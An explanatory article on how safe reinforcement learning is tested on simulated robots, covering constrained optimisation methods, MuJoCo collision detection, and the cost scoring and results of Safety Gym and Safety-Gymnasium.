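# How safe reinforcement learning is tested on simulated robots and how collisions are scored

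## What safe reinforcement learning is and how a simulator registers a collision

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A policy, usually a neural network, takes in a robot's sensor readings and outputs its next action. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a whole attempt. Safe reinforcement learning adds the requirement that the policy keep harmful events, such as collisions, below some limit. Researchers compare these methods mostly in simulation, where crashes cause no physical damage.

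In one kind of safe reinforcement learning task, a small wheeled robot has to reach a marked spot on an open floor. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained simulated robots on tasks of this kind in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The robot earns a small reward for each bit of progress and a large one on arrival. A new goal then appears somewhere else, and the task continues this way for 1,000 steps. In every episode (one attempt at the task), the simulator scatters the hazards over the floor afresh. They often lie on the way to the goal, and some don't slow the robot down, so a robot trained on reward alone will tend to drive straight through them.

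An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and it learns to avoid hazards only after running into some. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as the central difficulty because they expect more robots to eventually learn outside the simulator. "Safe" can therefore describe either the training run or the finished policy. A finished policy may hardly ever collide even though its training run was full of collisions, and a benchmark that measures only the finished policy will miss those earlier collisions.

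### An average budget or a limit at every step

The usual formal statement of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and action, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost, which the simulator reports at each step alongside the reward, and a budget d. (Keeping the two numbers apart spares the designer from guessing in advance how much reward a collision is worth.) Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it in essentially this way:

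J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], the expected return of policy π

C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ], its expected cost

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over everything random in the policy and the world, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards and costs count for less.

Discounting is mathematically convenient, but it gives late collisions little weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. Experimenters often drop the discount. Stooke and colleagues constrain the undiscounted sum of costs over the episode. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe when its undiscounted episodic cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25.

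Policies with the same average cost can differ widely in their worst episodes. Suppose each bad step has a cost of 1 and the limit d on average cost is 25. A policy meets the limit if it takes 25 bad steps in every episode, or if it takes none in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Ray and colleagues mention two variants from earlier work that limit high-cost episodes instead: a limit on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level, and a limit on the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes.

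A state-wise constraint limits the cost at every step rather than on average. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, require c(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t, where c might be the robot's required clearance minus its actual clearance. Safe steps therefore cannot offset a violation at another step. The two formulations are equivalent when d is 0 and costs cannot be negative, because an average cost of zero then rules out any positive cost, except in events of probability zero.

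The state-wise version is probably closer to what most people mean by a safe robot, at least near a person, but it is harder to satisfy while the robot is still learning. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) points out that a policy that starts out random cannot meet it early in training without some prior knowledge of its environment. Most standard methods therefore aim to stay within the average budget.

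### Training towards a budget

The commonest approach is the Lagrangian method. It turns the constraint into a penalty, so that the learning algorithm maximises

J(π) − λ × C(π)

and it adjusts λ, the weight of the penalty, as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + rate × (cost − d))

Suppose the rate is 0.05, the budget is 25, and the latest batch of episodes had an average cost of 60. The cost is 35 over budget, so the weight rises by 0.05 × 35 = 1.75. If the weight started at 0, each unit of cost now cancels 1.75 units of return, and the next updates push the policy away from the hazards. If the average cost then drops to 15, the weight falls by only 0.5, to 1.25, so the policy is still penalized even though its cost is well under budget.

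The weight is a running total of past excesses, so it reacts late in both directions, which is a known weakness. Stooke and colleagues saw cost overshoot the limit or swing around it in most tasks in Safety Gym, OpenAI's suite of simulated robot tasks. A higher rate shrinks the swings, but at high rates the weight fluctuated wildly and the final return was lower.

Their remedy, PID-Lagrangian, adapts the controllers engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. It sets the weight to the sum of three terms: the accumulated excess as before, the current excess, and the latest rise in cost (a fall adds nothing). In their experiments, the second term damped most of the oscillation while return stayed relatively high, and the third could slow a rising cost before it reached the limit.

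Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, has no slowly adapting weight. At each update it looks for the policy with the largest estimated gain in return among those whose estimated cost stays within d and whose choices differ from the current policy's, on average, by no more than a small amount δ. The new policy has to stay close because the estimates come from data that the current one gathered. Achiam and colleagues also prove how far a single update can overshoot the budget:

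C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

The term ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 × ε, so the guarantee is loose for a budget of 25 unless ε is tiny. The working algorithm also only approximates the update that the proof covers.

FOCOPS starts from nearly the same problem and needs less computation. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced it, presents it as a way round the inversion of a very large matrix that CPO requires. It first sets the neural network aside and finds the best permissible policy directly. In the compact version that *CSPO* (2026) gives, the new probability of an action is proportional to

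old probability × exp( (Aᵣ − ν × A꜀) / β )

where Aᵣ is how much more return than average the action brings, A꜀ is how much more cost, and ν and β set the strength of the penalty and the size of the change. The network then learns to imitate that ideal policy as closely as it can.

P3O and CRPO do not use the Lagrangian update of the weight. As Tomilin and colleagues describe them, P3O keeps raising a penalty coefficient while the policy breaks the constraint, which pushes the policy back towards the permitted range. CRPO has no penalty coefficient. It estimates the current cost, then takes a step that improves reward if the estimate is within the budget, or one that reduces cost if it is not. With a budget of d = 25, an estimate of 24 leads to a pure reward step and an estimate of 26 to a pure cost step.

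*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) changes the task and leaves the learning algorithm alone. It adds the unspent budget to what the policy observes. The budget starts at d and shrinks with every cost, and once it falls below zero, a large fixed penalty replaces the ordinary task score at each remaining step. Because the method tracks the budget within each episode, it aims to keep episodes within budget with probability one. The policy with 250 bad steps in every tenth episode would not meet that standard. The paper gives landing a plane as an example where a probability of 0.99 may not be enough. The changed task is strictly equivalent to the constrained one only if the penalty is infinite, but a program has to use a large finite penalty.

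### Correcting the action

Another family of methods steps in later, between the policy's proposal and the motors. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues is the simplest to follow. Before training proper, they let the robot act at random for 1,000 episodes and fit a network that predicts how a safety signal (closeness to a wall, for instance) will change over one step. The prediction is linear in the action a:

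signal after the step ≈ signal now + g · a

The vector g holds one sensitivity for each component of the action, and the network computes it from the current state. The layer then replaces the proposed action with the nearest one for which the predicted signal stays within its limit. If no more than one limit is in play at a time, the answer takes two lines of arithmetic:

overshoot = signal now + g · a − limit

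corrected action = a − g × max(0, overshoot) / (g · g)

For example, a robot might be 0.30 m from a wall and have to stay at least 0.10 m away. The signal is the negative of the distance, so it starts at −0.30 and must not exceed −0.10. The policy proposes a forward command of 1.0, and g, the predicted change in the signal per unit of forward command, is 0.25. The predicted signal is therefore −0.05, which exceeds the limit by 0.05, and the correction is 0.25 × 0.05 / 0.0625 = 0.2. The robot receives a command of 0.8 and stops 0.10 m from the wall. A steering command that had no effect on the signal would not be changed.

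Dalal and colleagues report no violations during training with the layer in place, but their tasks suit it well. An object moves inside a bounded region, one boundary is nearest at any moment, and a small margin is enough to allow for inertia. A heavy arm at full speed may have to start braking many steps ahead, and an arm between a table and a shelf can approach two limits at once. The layer also depends on a signal that changes gradually, because a flag that jumps from 0 to 1 on impact has no slope to predict from.

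Liu and colleagues use a more elaborate version that reshapes the action space so that the available actions satisfy the constraints locally. Another elaborate version, a shield, lets through only actions it has verified as safe.

### How a physics engine finds a contact

Every method gets its cost from the simulator, and someone has to decide which simulated events count toward it. Safety Gym and CRAX both run on versions of MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and push on one another. The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual describes the procedure and the mathematics behind it.

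Each body in a MuJoCo model has one or more geoms, which are rigid shapes such as spheres, capsules, boxes or triangle meshes. MuJoCo detects collisions using these geoms, which are often cruder than the object on the screen. It normally replaces a mesh with its convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that encloses it. A bowl therefore collides as if it were filled to the brim, unless the modeller builds it from several pieces.

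A model with n geoms has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might touch, which is 1,225 pairs for 50 geoms. Checking them all in detail would take too long, so the engine first uses boxes around the bodies and their geoms to discard pairs that are too far apart. It also skips pairs on the same body and, by default, pairs on two bodies that share a joint, since those would always be touching. Each geom also has settings that determine which others it can collide with. A designer can use these to make an object that the robot passes straight through, and the engine will never register a contact for it, even when the image shows an overlap.

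The pairs left after the rough pass go to a second, exact pass, which returns a contact point, a direction perpendicular to the surfaces, and a distance. The distance is positive when the shapes are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. Other engines use the same order. Genesis World's *Rigid collision* describes a rough pass, an exact pass and then a calculation of the forces.

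Shapes in MuJoCo normally overlap slightly when they touch because its contacts are soft. At each time step, the engine solves an optimisation problem to find the forces that push them apart. These forces depend on the motion and on the stiffness and damping that the modeller chose for the contact. Two simulations of the same bump can therefore produce different forces, so a score based on force also depends on those settings.

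Several details in MuJoCo matter to anyone who wants to turn its output into a collision count:

- Each geom has a margin and a gap. The engine lists a contact when the distance is within margin plus gap, but it produces a force only within the margin. With a margin of 0 and a gap of 10 mm, two shapes 5 mm apart appear in the contact list although they have not touched.
- One touch can produce several entries. A box that lies flat on a plane gives up to four.
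- The list covers every kind of contact, so a robot that stands on the floor is in contact at every step. The benchmark has to say which pairs are bad.
- Time moves in jumps. At a time step of 2 milliseconds, a pellet 4 mm wide that flies at 5 m/s moves 10 mm per step, and it can cross a sheet 2 mm thick without ever overlapping it. MuJoCo has an option that looks ahead along the motion to prevent this, but the user must switch it on.

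The last of these is unlikely to affect a slow robot with thick limbs. A related problem, which is easier to overlook, arises if the scoring code reads the contact list only when the policy chooses a new action. That often happens only once in several physics steps, so the code can miss a brief collision in between.

Instead of reading the contact list, the scoring code can measure how far some part of the robot is from an object or zone and compare the result with a threshold. This distance test needs no physical obstacle or force, and it can give a warning before anything touches. Liu and colleagues use such tests for collision avoidance. They place points at relevant positions on the robot, find the signed distance from each point to the nearest surface (negative inside the object), and require it to stay above that point's threshold. For complicated shapes such as a person, they get the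 distance from a neural network.

Whether a simulator registers a collision depends heavily on which points the code measures. Consider a round robot with a radius of 0.1 m and a round hazard with a radius of 0.2 m. A test on the robot's centre registers a collision when the centre is 0.2 m from the middle of the hazard, by which time the robot's front edge is already 0.1 m inside. A contact test between two solid shapes of the same sizes would register one at 0.3 m, when they first touch. If the robot's centre comes no closer than 0.25 m to the middle of the hazard, only the contact test counts a collision. But the contact test doesn't distinguish a robot that misses a person by a millimetre from one on the far side of the room.

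### What "high-dimensional" means

Papers in this field often describe their tasks as high-dimensional, which can refer to the robot's body or to what the policy observes. A task can be high-dimensional in one sense but not the other.

The relevant numbers for a robot's body are its degrees of freedom (the independent ways it can move) and its actuators (the motors or similar devices that the policy commands). An example model in MuJoCo's manual has 13 degrees of freedom. Seven belong to an arm, with three from a ball joint and four from hinges, and the other six belong to a loose object that can move and turn freely. A robot with two driven wheels is simpler. Liu and colleagues describe one using three numbers for its position and heading and two for its commands, forward speed and turning rate.

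The observation can contain many numbers for either robot. In Safety Gym, the policy receives coarse readings like those from lidar, which measures distances with light, and internal readings such as joint positions and velocities. If the wheeled robot gets 16 lidar-like readings for each of three kinds of object, its observation already has 48 numbers, although its body has only three degrees of freedom. The mismatch is larger with a camera, since the images in CRAX measure 64 by 64, or 4,096 pixels. Ray and colleagues call all 18 of their benchmark environments high-dimensional, and the robots in that suite range from a point-like body to a four-legged one with 12 joints.

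A robot's body matters more for collisions than the length of its observation. A longer observation gives the network more to process, but it adds no new part that could hit something. An extra link could hit the robot's other links as well as its surroundings. When a wheeled robot steers around a table, its whole body moves together, whereas an arm can bring its hand safely to a cup while its elbow hits the table.

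## Safety Gym: one unit of cost for each unsafe step

In 2019, papers on safe reinforcement learning used different tasks and measures of safety, which made their methods hard to compare. Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym that November as a shared set of tasks. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe during it, and 0 otherwise. Several later benchmarks start from this rule, and CRAX uses the same budget of 25 that Ray and colleagues used in their experiments.

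### Why the cost is separate from the reward

Ray and colleagues see two problems with subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every collision instead of using a separate cost. First, the designer has to choose the penalty before training and can't calculate how safe the resulting policy will be. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to accept collisions, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing at all. Second, even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy doesn't limit collisions during training.

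OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the release, uses the example of a self-driving car to illustrate the first problem. The car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If a trip pays 10 and the fine is 5, a reckless car that completes three trips an hour with two collisions makes 20 an hour. A careful car that completes one and a half trips an hour with no collisions makes 15, so training favours reckless driving. If the fine is 10, the reckless car makes 10 and careful driving pays better. To pick the right fine, the designer would need to know all these numbers beforehand. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. In the Lagrangian method, the weight λ is the fine that the algorithm adjusts.

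A budget also suits a typical safety requirement. Ray and colleagues argue that there is generally a point beyond which reducing unsafe events further does not make a system meaningfully safer, and the budget marks that point. Multi-objective reinforcement learning also keeps several scores separate, but it has no standard way to mark such a point.

Some researchers doubt that this helps much, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and a badly written constraint can lead to dangerous behaviour just as a badly written reward can. Ray and colleagues reply that a cost function, like a reward function, can come from human data instead of a designer's guess. They also conjecture that rules about what not to do carry over between tasks better than goals do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for striking a person applies whatever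 the robot is building. They did not test this conjecture, though they recommend Safety Gym for experiments on it. The objection applies to some extent to Safety Gym itself, because its cost function leaves out certain contacts.

Training with constraints is still dangerous, because standard methods have to keep running into hazards to learn about them. Ray and colleagues expected methods that store old experience or learn a model of the world to do better.

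### Robots, tasks and obstacles

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane and is easy to steer, because one actuator turns it and another drives it forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels with a motor each and a third that rolls freely, so it has to coordinate both motors even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs, each with two controls at the hip and one at the knee, or 12 in total. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that random actions would keep it upright and move it around a little. Otherwise, the robot might spend its early training episodes lying on the floor.

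Each robot can attempt three tasks:

- In Goal, the robot drives or walks to a marked area, and a new area then appears elsewhere.
- In Button, several buttons stand on the floor and one is highlighted. The robot has to touch that one, after which the simulator highlights another.
- In Push, the robot has to move a box into the goal area. It earns reward for getting closer to the box and for getting the box closer to the goal.

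Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has nothing unsafe, so researchers can check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. Level 1 adds some unsafe elements and level 2 adds many more. This makes 27 environments, 18 of which have a cost.

The unsafe elements come in five kinds:

| Element | What it is | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor with no physical body | Being inside it |
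| Vase | A small block that stands for a fragile object | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A rigid obstacle that cannot move | Touching it |
| Button | A fixed target in the Button task | Pressing any button except the highlighted one |
| Gremlin | An object that keeps moving | Touching it |

Hazards appear in all three tasks. The robot must also avoid vases in level 2 of Goal and pillars in level 2 of Push. Both levels of Button have gremlins and wrong buttons as well as hazards.

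Safety Gym calculates its lidar-like readings from the known positions of the objects, with a separate set of readings for each kind of object. The policy therefore receives the direction and rough distance of a hazard, which a real laser scanner could not detect because a hazard is a circle on the floor with nothing to reflect the beam. The policy also does not need to distinguish vases from pillars. This makes the tasks easier to learn but leaves out much of what makes collision avoidance difficult on a real robot.

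### Why the total is not a collision count

A robot passes straight through a hazard, and the cost measures how long it spends inside. OpenAI's release post describes the unsafe event as running into clutter, which fits vases and pillars well enough but not hazards.

If a hazard is 0.4 m across and a robot drives through the middle of it at 0.02 m per step, the crossing takes 20 steps and adds 20 units of cost. At twice the speed, the same route adds only 10. A policy that has to cross a hazard can therefore lower its cost by speeding up, which would be the wrong behavior to teach a robot near people.

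Touching a solid object also adds one unit of cost per step. A robot that brushes a pillar for one step adds 1, and a robot that gets stuck against it for 100 steps adds 100. The cost doesn't depend on force, so a gentle touch and a hard impact of the same length count the same. An episodic cost of 20 could come from one pass through a hazard, one long contact with a pillar, or 20 separate one-step bumps.

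An unsafe step also has a cost of 1 no matter how many unsafe things happen in it, such as when the robot touches a vase while standing in a hazard. Safety Gym reports each kind of cost separately alongside the combined figure, so a researcher could set a different limit for each, but the standard protocol uses only the combined figure. Under that protocol, a policy that reaches the limit only by touching vases is scored as equally safe as one that reaches it only by entering hazards.

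A vase can add cost even when the robot isn't touching it. ALF, a software library for reinforcement learning, lists separate Safety Gym signals for vase contact, displacement and velocity. Under Safety Gym's default settings, only contact and velocity add cost. A vase that slides away after a knock therefore keeps adding cost until it stops, but adds none afterwards for being out of place.

Buttons are the clearest case in which the cost depends on a label as well as on the physics. The robot earns a reward for touching the highlighted button and incurs a cost for touching any other, although the two contacts are physically alike. When the highlight moves to a different button, touching that button earns a reward instead of incurring a cost.

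The robot can hit the single vase in level 1 of Goal and the single pillar in level 1 of Push without adding to its cost. According to Safety Gym's readme, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, when a designer adds an obstacle to a scene, the penalty for hitting it stays off until they switch it on separately. (Safety-Gymnasium, a later version of these tasks, kept the exemption for the vase.) A policy could knock the vase around in every episode of level 1 of Goal and still have a cost of zero. A robot can also exceed the cost budget in hazards alone, without touching a solid object. This is one reason a ranking by cost can differ from a ranking by collision-free rate.

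### Return, episodic cost and cost rate

Ray and colleagues evaluate a method on the constrained problem from the previous section, without discounting and with the combined cost of 0 or 1. They record three numbers throughout training:

- the average return per episode
- the average episodic cost, which is the quantity the budget limits
- the cost rate, which is all the cost since training began divided by the number of steps so far

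The first two describe the current policy, while the third covers the whole training run, including everything the robot did before it learned to avoid hazards.

Their experiments use a budget of d = 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, so a policy is within budget if it is unsafe in no more than 2.5 percent of its steps on average. Point and Car train for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. Doggo trains for 100 million steps, or 100,000 episodes. With a fixed episode length, there is a simple test of whether the average training episode met the budget:

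cost rate × episode length ≤ d

With these numbers, a run passes if its cost rate is at most 25 / 1,000 = 0.025. A run with a rate of 0.02 passes because its average cost per episode is 20, and a run with a rate of 0.063 fails because its average is 63. A passing run can still include many unsafe steps. At a rate of exactly 0.025, a Point robot takes 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps of training, and a Doggo robot takes 2.5 million over 100 million.

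To compare training runs, some earlier papers judged the learning curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes in cost. Others counted every unsafe event in training. Ray and colleagues prefer the second approach, but they divide the count by the number of steps, a choice they call potentially controversial.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the cost rate mainly because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events for the same amount of experience. The paper also considers a rate easier to interpret than a total and useful for rough comparisons between runs of different lengths. The rate counts every unsafe step, including those within the budget of 25 per episode, because equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. A measure that counted only the excess over 25 would score an episode with a cost of 25 the same as one with a cost of 0.

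A longer training run can have a much lower cost rate even though it contains more unsafe steps, as "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges. Suppose a robot is unsafe in 10 percent of its first million steps and in 1 percent of the next nine million. Its cost rate falls from 0.1 after the first million steps to 0.019 at the end, which is within the limit, but the number of unsafe steps rises from 100,000 to 190,000.

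They also admit that the cost rate hides oscillation. If every episode of one run has a cost of 25, and the episodes of another alternate between 0 and 50, both runs have a rate of 0.025. The second run is less desirable because half of its episodes reach twice the budget and the final policy depends on when training happens to stop. Lagrangian methods, which researchers compare most often, are prone to such swings. The curve of episodic cost over time shows them, so it is worth reading alongside the rate.

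### Normalised scores and the dominance rule

Returns and costs differ a great deal between environments, so a plain average would give too much weight to those with large numbers. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each result by that of a reference method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO is a standard learning algorithm that limits how far the policy changes at each update. They train it on reward alone, so it has no incentive to avoid anything unsafe. The normalised scores are:

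normalised return = return / PPO's return

normalised violation = max(0, cost − d) / max(0.000001, PPO's cost − d)

normalised cost rate = cost rate / PPO's cost rate

"Cost" here means average episodic cost. The tiny number in the second formula prevents a division by zero where PPO itself stays within budget.

zifanwu (2024), in *CAL*, includes a copy of the PPO reference scores with the code for a later learning method. For Point on level 1 of Goal, they are a return of 25.2, an episodic cost of 53.1 and a cost rate of 0.063. Suppose another method reaches a return of 15, a cost of 32 and a rate of 0.03. Its normalised return is 15 / 25.2 = 0.60, its violation is 7 / 28.1 = 0.25, and its normalised cost rate is 0.03 / 0.063 = 0.48. If its cost were 25 or less, the violation would be zero. It could not go below zero, so a good result in one environment cannot cancel an excess in another.

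The violation score can exaggerate small differences. For Doggo on level 1 of Push, PPO's reference cost is 30.0, about 5 over budget. On level 2 of Button it is 311.9, about 287 over. One extra unit of cost therefore adds nearly 60 times as much to the normalised violation on Push as on Button, so a single environment where PPO is barely over budget can dominate an average.

To decide which of two trained policies is better, Ray and colleagues first check the budget. Any policy that exceeds it ranks below every policy that meets it. If policies A and B both meet it after the same amount of training, A dominates B in either of these cases:

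- A's return is at least as high and its cost rate is lower.
- A's return is higher and its cost rate is no higher.

The rule often gives no winner. Suppose A has a return of 15 and a cost rate of 0.020, while B has 12 and 0.015. Neither dominates, because A is better at the task but B was safer in training. The budget check is pass or fail, however small the violation. A robot that stands still in the Goal task passes with a cost of zero, because episodes begin with the robot outside every hazard. It therefore ranks above a robot that reaches many goals at an average cost of 26, just over the budget. Ray and colleagues say that other rules may suit other situations, and when they average over many environments, they accept a violation that can't be distinguished from zero given the noise.

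### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues compared five methods on the 18 environments with a cost, using three random seeds for each. PPO and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an older method that also limits the size of each update, trained on reward alone. Two others were Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms. The fifth was CPO, which builds the constraint into each update. The averages at the end of training, all relative to PPO, were:

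| Method | Normalised violation | Normalised return | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.094 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.331 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods came close to the budget on average, but their return was two thirds to three quarters lower than PPO's. The loss was larger where the floor was more crowded. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.509 of PPO's return at level 1 and 0.153 at level 2.

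The normalised cost rates are relative to PPO's rate, which differs between environments, so the reference scores are needed to check whether training stayed within budget. Dividing the permitted rate of 0.025 by PPO's rate in each of the 18 environments and averaging the results gives about 0.25. PPO-Lagrangian's normalised rate of 0.245 is just below that figure and TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.265 is just above it, so on average both trained at roughly the permitted rate. CPO's 0.646 is far above 0.25. Because these are averages, a good result in one environment can hide a bad one in another.

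CPO had more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but the dominance rule places it below both because it exceeded the budget. This contradicted the original CPO paper, where Achiam and colleagues found that CPO enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. (Achiam worked on both papers.) Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO's updates and infer that their environments are harder than those in earlier tests. The 2019 version of CPO also left out a learned predictor of failures that the original had used to shape the cost. Ray and colleagues tuned each method's settings by hand, and they warn that the scores may not be the best each could achieve.

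Over all 18 environments, TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate. On the six Point environments, TRPO-Lagrangian did better on both measures, with a return of 0.565 against 0.348 and a cost rate of 0.274 against 0.278. With three seeds, the difference in cost rate could easily be noise, but the difference in return is much larger.

### The results for Doggo

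The Lagrangian methods did worst on the robot with the most complex body. On the six Doggo environments, the averages were:

| Method | Normalised violation | Normalised return | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.513 | 0.688 | 1.029 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.021 | 0.0 | 0.218 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.019 | 0.054 | 0.277 |
| CPO | 1.065 | 0.552 | 0.878 |

Both Lagrangian methods stayed near the budget, but their policies made almost no progress on the tasks. Judged by violation alone, they would seem to have worked about as well on Doggo as on Point. CPO learned to move, but its violation was slightly worse than that of PPO, which had no constraint. The 1.513 for TRPO may partly reflect level 1 of Push, where a small excess in cost produces a large normalised violation.

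The failure with Doggo arose when the robot had to learn to walk and avoid hazards at the same time. Without a constraint, PPO could teach Doggo to walk and reach goals, and its reference return on level 1 of Goal was 50.2 with Doggo and 25.2 with Point. With Car, the Lagrangian methods kept more than a third of PPO's return. Ray and colleagues do not isolate a cause. One plausible explanation is that a robot with no useful gait earns little reward, so a growing penalty on cost may teach it to stay where it is before it has learned to walk well.

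These scores are now mainly a historical baseline. OpenAI has archived the code and expects no further updates. According to Safety-Gymnasium, the code depends on a version of its MuJoCo interface from October 2019. Later scores under the same environment names are not always comparable with the original ones. In the version of Safety Gym that zifanwu distributes with CAL, level 1 of Push has five pillars in fixed positions, and touching any of them adds cost. The 2019 version had one pillar, which the robot could hit without adding cost.

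## Safety-Gymnasium: the same scoring on more robots and tasks

OpenAI's code for Safety Gym uses MuJoCo through an interface called mujoco-py, which received no updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) connects the tasks to MuJoCo directly and adds new ones. The suite installs with one command and renders images on an ordinary processor about twice as fast as Safety Gym. It keeps the Goal, Button and Push tasks, with the same kinds of obstacles.

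Ji and colleagues also changed the physical parameters of Point and Car, because both robots had oscillated too much as they moved, and trained PPO again to produce new reference scores. On level 1 of Goal with Point, PPO's episodic cost is 48.2, close to the earlier 53.1. On level 2 of Button with Doggo, it is 194.6, down from 311.9. Some of that difference may come from the training rather than the simulator.

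### New robots, cameras and hands

The suite adds two robots to Point, Car and Doggo. Racecar steers like a real car, with one control for rear-wheel speed and another for front-wheel angle. Ant has four legs with two actuators each, or eight in total, compared with Doggo's 12.

In the multi-agent tasks, several policies control one robot. For example, one policy may move Ant's front legs while another moves its back legs, or each leg may have its own policy. The policies share a reward, but each has its own cost limits.

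The vision tasks replace the lidar-like readings with camera images, with or without depth, so the policy has to recognise each obstacle by its appearance. Three of them take place on a construction site, where the robot operates machines, docks at marked spots or moves a box. Depending on the task, it has to avoid other robots, exhaust fans or fuel drums. In the fourth, Race, the robot has to reach a goal without straying onto the grass or hitting roadside objects.

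The hand tasks run in Isaac Gym, a simulator that computes many copies of a scene in parallel on a graphics card. A ball drops near the right hand, which has to grasp it and throw it to the left hand. The left hand then catches the ball and puts it at a target. The reward at each step is

reward = exp( −0.2 × (α × distance + rotation) )

where distance is how far the ball is from the target, rotation is how far it is turned from the desired orientation, and α sets the balance between the two. The reward is 1 when the ball is exactly in place and falls towards 0 as it gets further away.

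The cost in the hand tasks depends only on the joint angles of a forefinger, so collisions between the two hands add nothing to it. In Safety Joint, a joint that can swing 20 degrees either way has to stay within 10 degrees, and each step outside that range adds a cost of 1. Safety Finger adds two joints that can bend from 0 to 90 degrees and have to stay between 22.5 and 67.5. A step in that task has a cost of 1 if one or more of the three joints are out of range.

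### Which tasks score a collision

Goal, Push and Button are the tasks that resemble collision avoidance:

| Task | What adds cost |
|---|---|
| Goal | Entering a hazard; touching or displacing a vase |
| Push | Entering a hazard; touching a pillar |
| Button | Entering a hazard; contact with a gremlin; pressing a wrong button |
| Circle | Being beyond a boundary |
| Velocity | Moving faster than a limit |
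| Hand tasks | Moving a finger joint out of its permitted range |

As in Safety Gym, which obstacles appear depends on the level. Ji and colleagues describe the rule for vases as covering both touching and displacement, but their wording makes it unclear whether a knock that does both counts once or twice.

The Safety-Gymnasium simulator returns one reward and one cost at each step. Ji and colleagues' formal definition allows several costs, each with its own limit, but their experiments set a single limit of 25 on the total cost of an episode. The meaning of that limit depends on how the simulator combines costs within a step. A step with two violations has a cost of 1 under Safety Gym's combined rule, but the cost would be 2 if the violations were added together.

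In Circle, the robot earns the most by running fast around a circle, part of which lies beyond a boundary:

reward = (v · [−y, x]) / (1 + | √(x² + y²) − r |)

cost = 1 if |x| > x_lim, otherwise 0

Here x and y are the robot's position, v is its velocity, r is the radius of the circle and x_lim is the distance from the centre to the boundary. The suite marks the boundary with walls that the robot can cross. Ji and colleagues describe the cost as a penalty for crossing a wall, but their formula adds cost for every step the robot spends on the far side. PPO's level 1 costs, about 203 per episode with Point and 420 with Ant, fit the formula better than that description.

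Velocity has no obstacles. The robot earns reward for moving forwards, and each step above a speed limit adds a cost of 1. For a robot that moves on a plane, the speed is √(vₓ² + vᵧ²), so moving sideways counts too. PPO optimizes only the reward, so nothing trains the robot to slow down, and with Ant the episodic cost is 944.

### SafePO and the 2023 comparison

Ji and colleagues also released SafePO, a library of 16 learning algorithms, and compared them on 54 environments. Forty of these combine the five robots with Goal, Button, Push and Circle at levels 1 and 2. The other 14 are Velocity tasks, six with one policy and eight with several. Only 30 of the 54 environments score contact or entry into a hazard, so an average over all 54 mixes collisions with speeding. The comparison excludes the camera and hand tasks.

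The normalised return is again the return divided by PPO's. The normalised cost is the episodic cost divided by the budget of 25, so a policy passes if it scores 1 or less. Unlike the 2019 violation score, the normalised cost does not depend on PPO's cost. A low return for PPO still raises other methods' normalised returns. On level 1 of Push with Point, PPO earned only 0.82, so another method's return of 4.35 was normalised to 5.30.

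Ji and colleagues' scores for level 1 of Goal, Button and Push with each of the five robots make 15 tasks. Counting how often each constrained method met the budget, and taking the median of its normalised returns, gives:

| Method | Tasks within budget, out of 15 | Median return relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 11 | 0.13 |
| CPPO-PID | 9 | 0.03 |
| CUP | 9 | 0.18 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 0.30 |
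| PCPO | 8 | 0.08 |
| CPO | 7 | 0.30 |
| RCPO | 7 | 0.33 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 0.25 |

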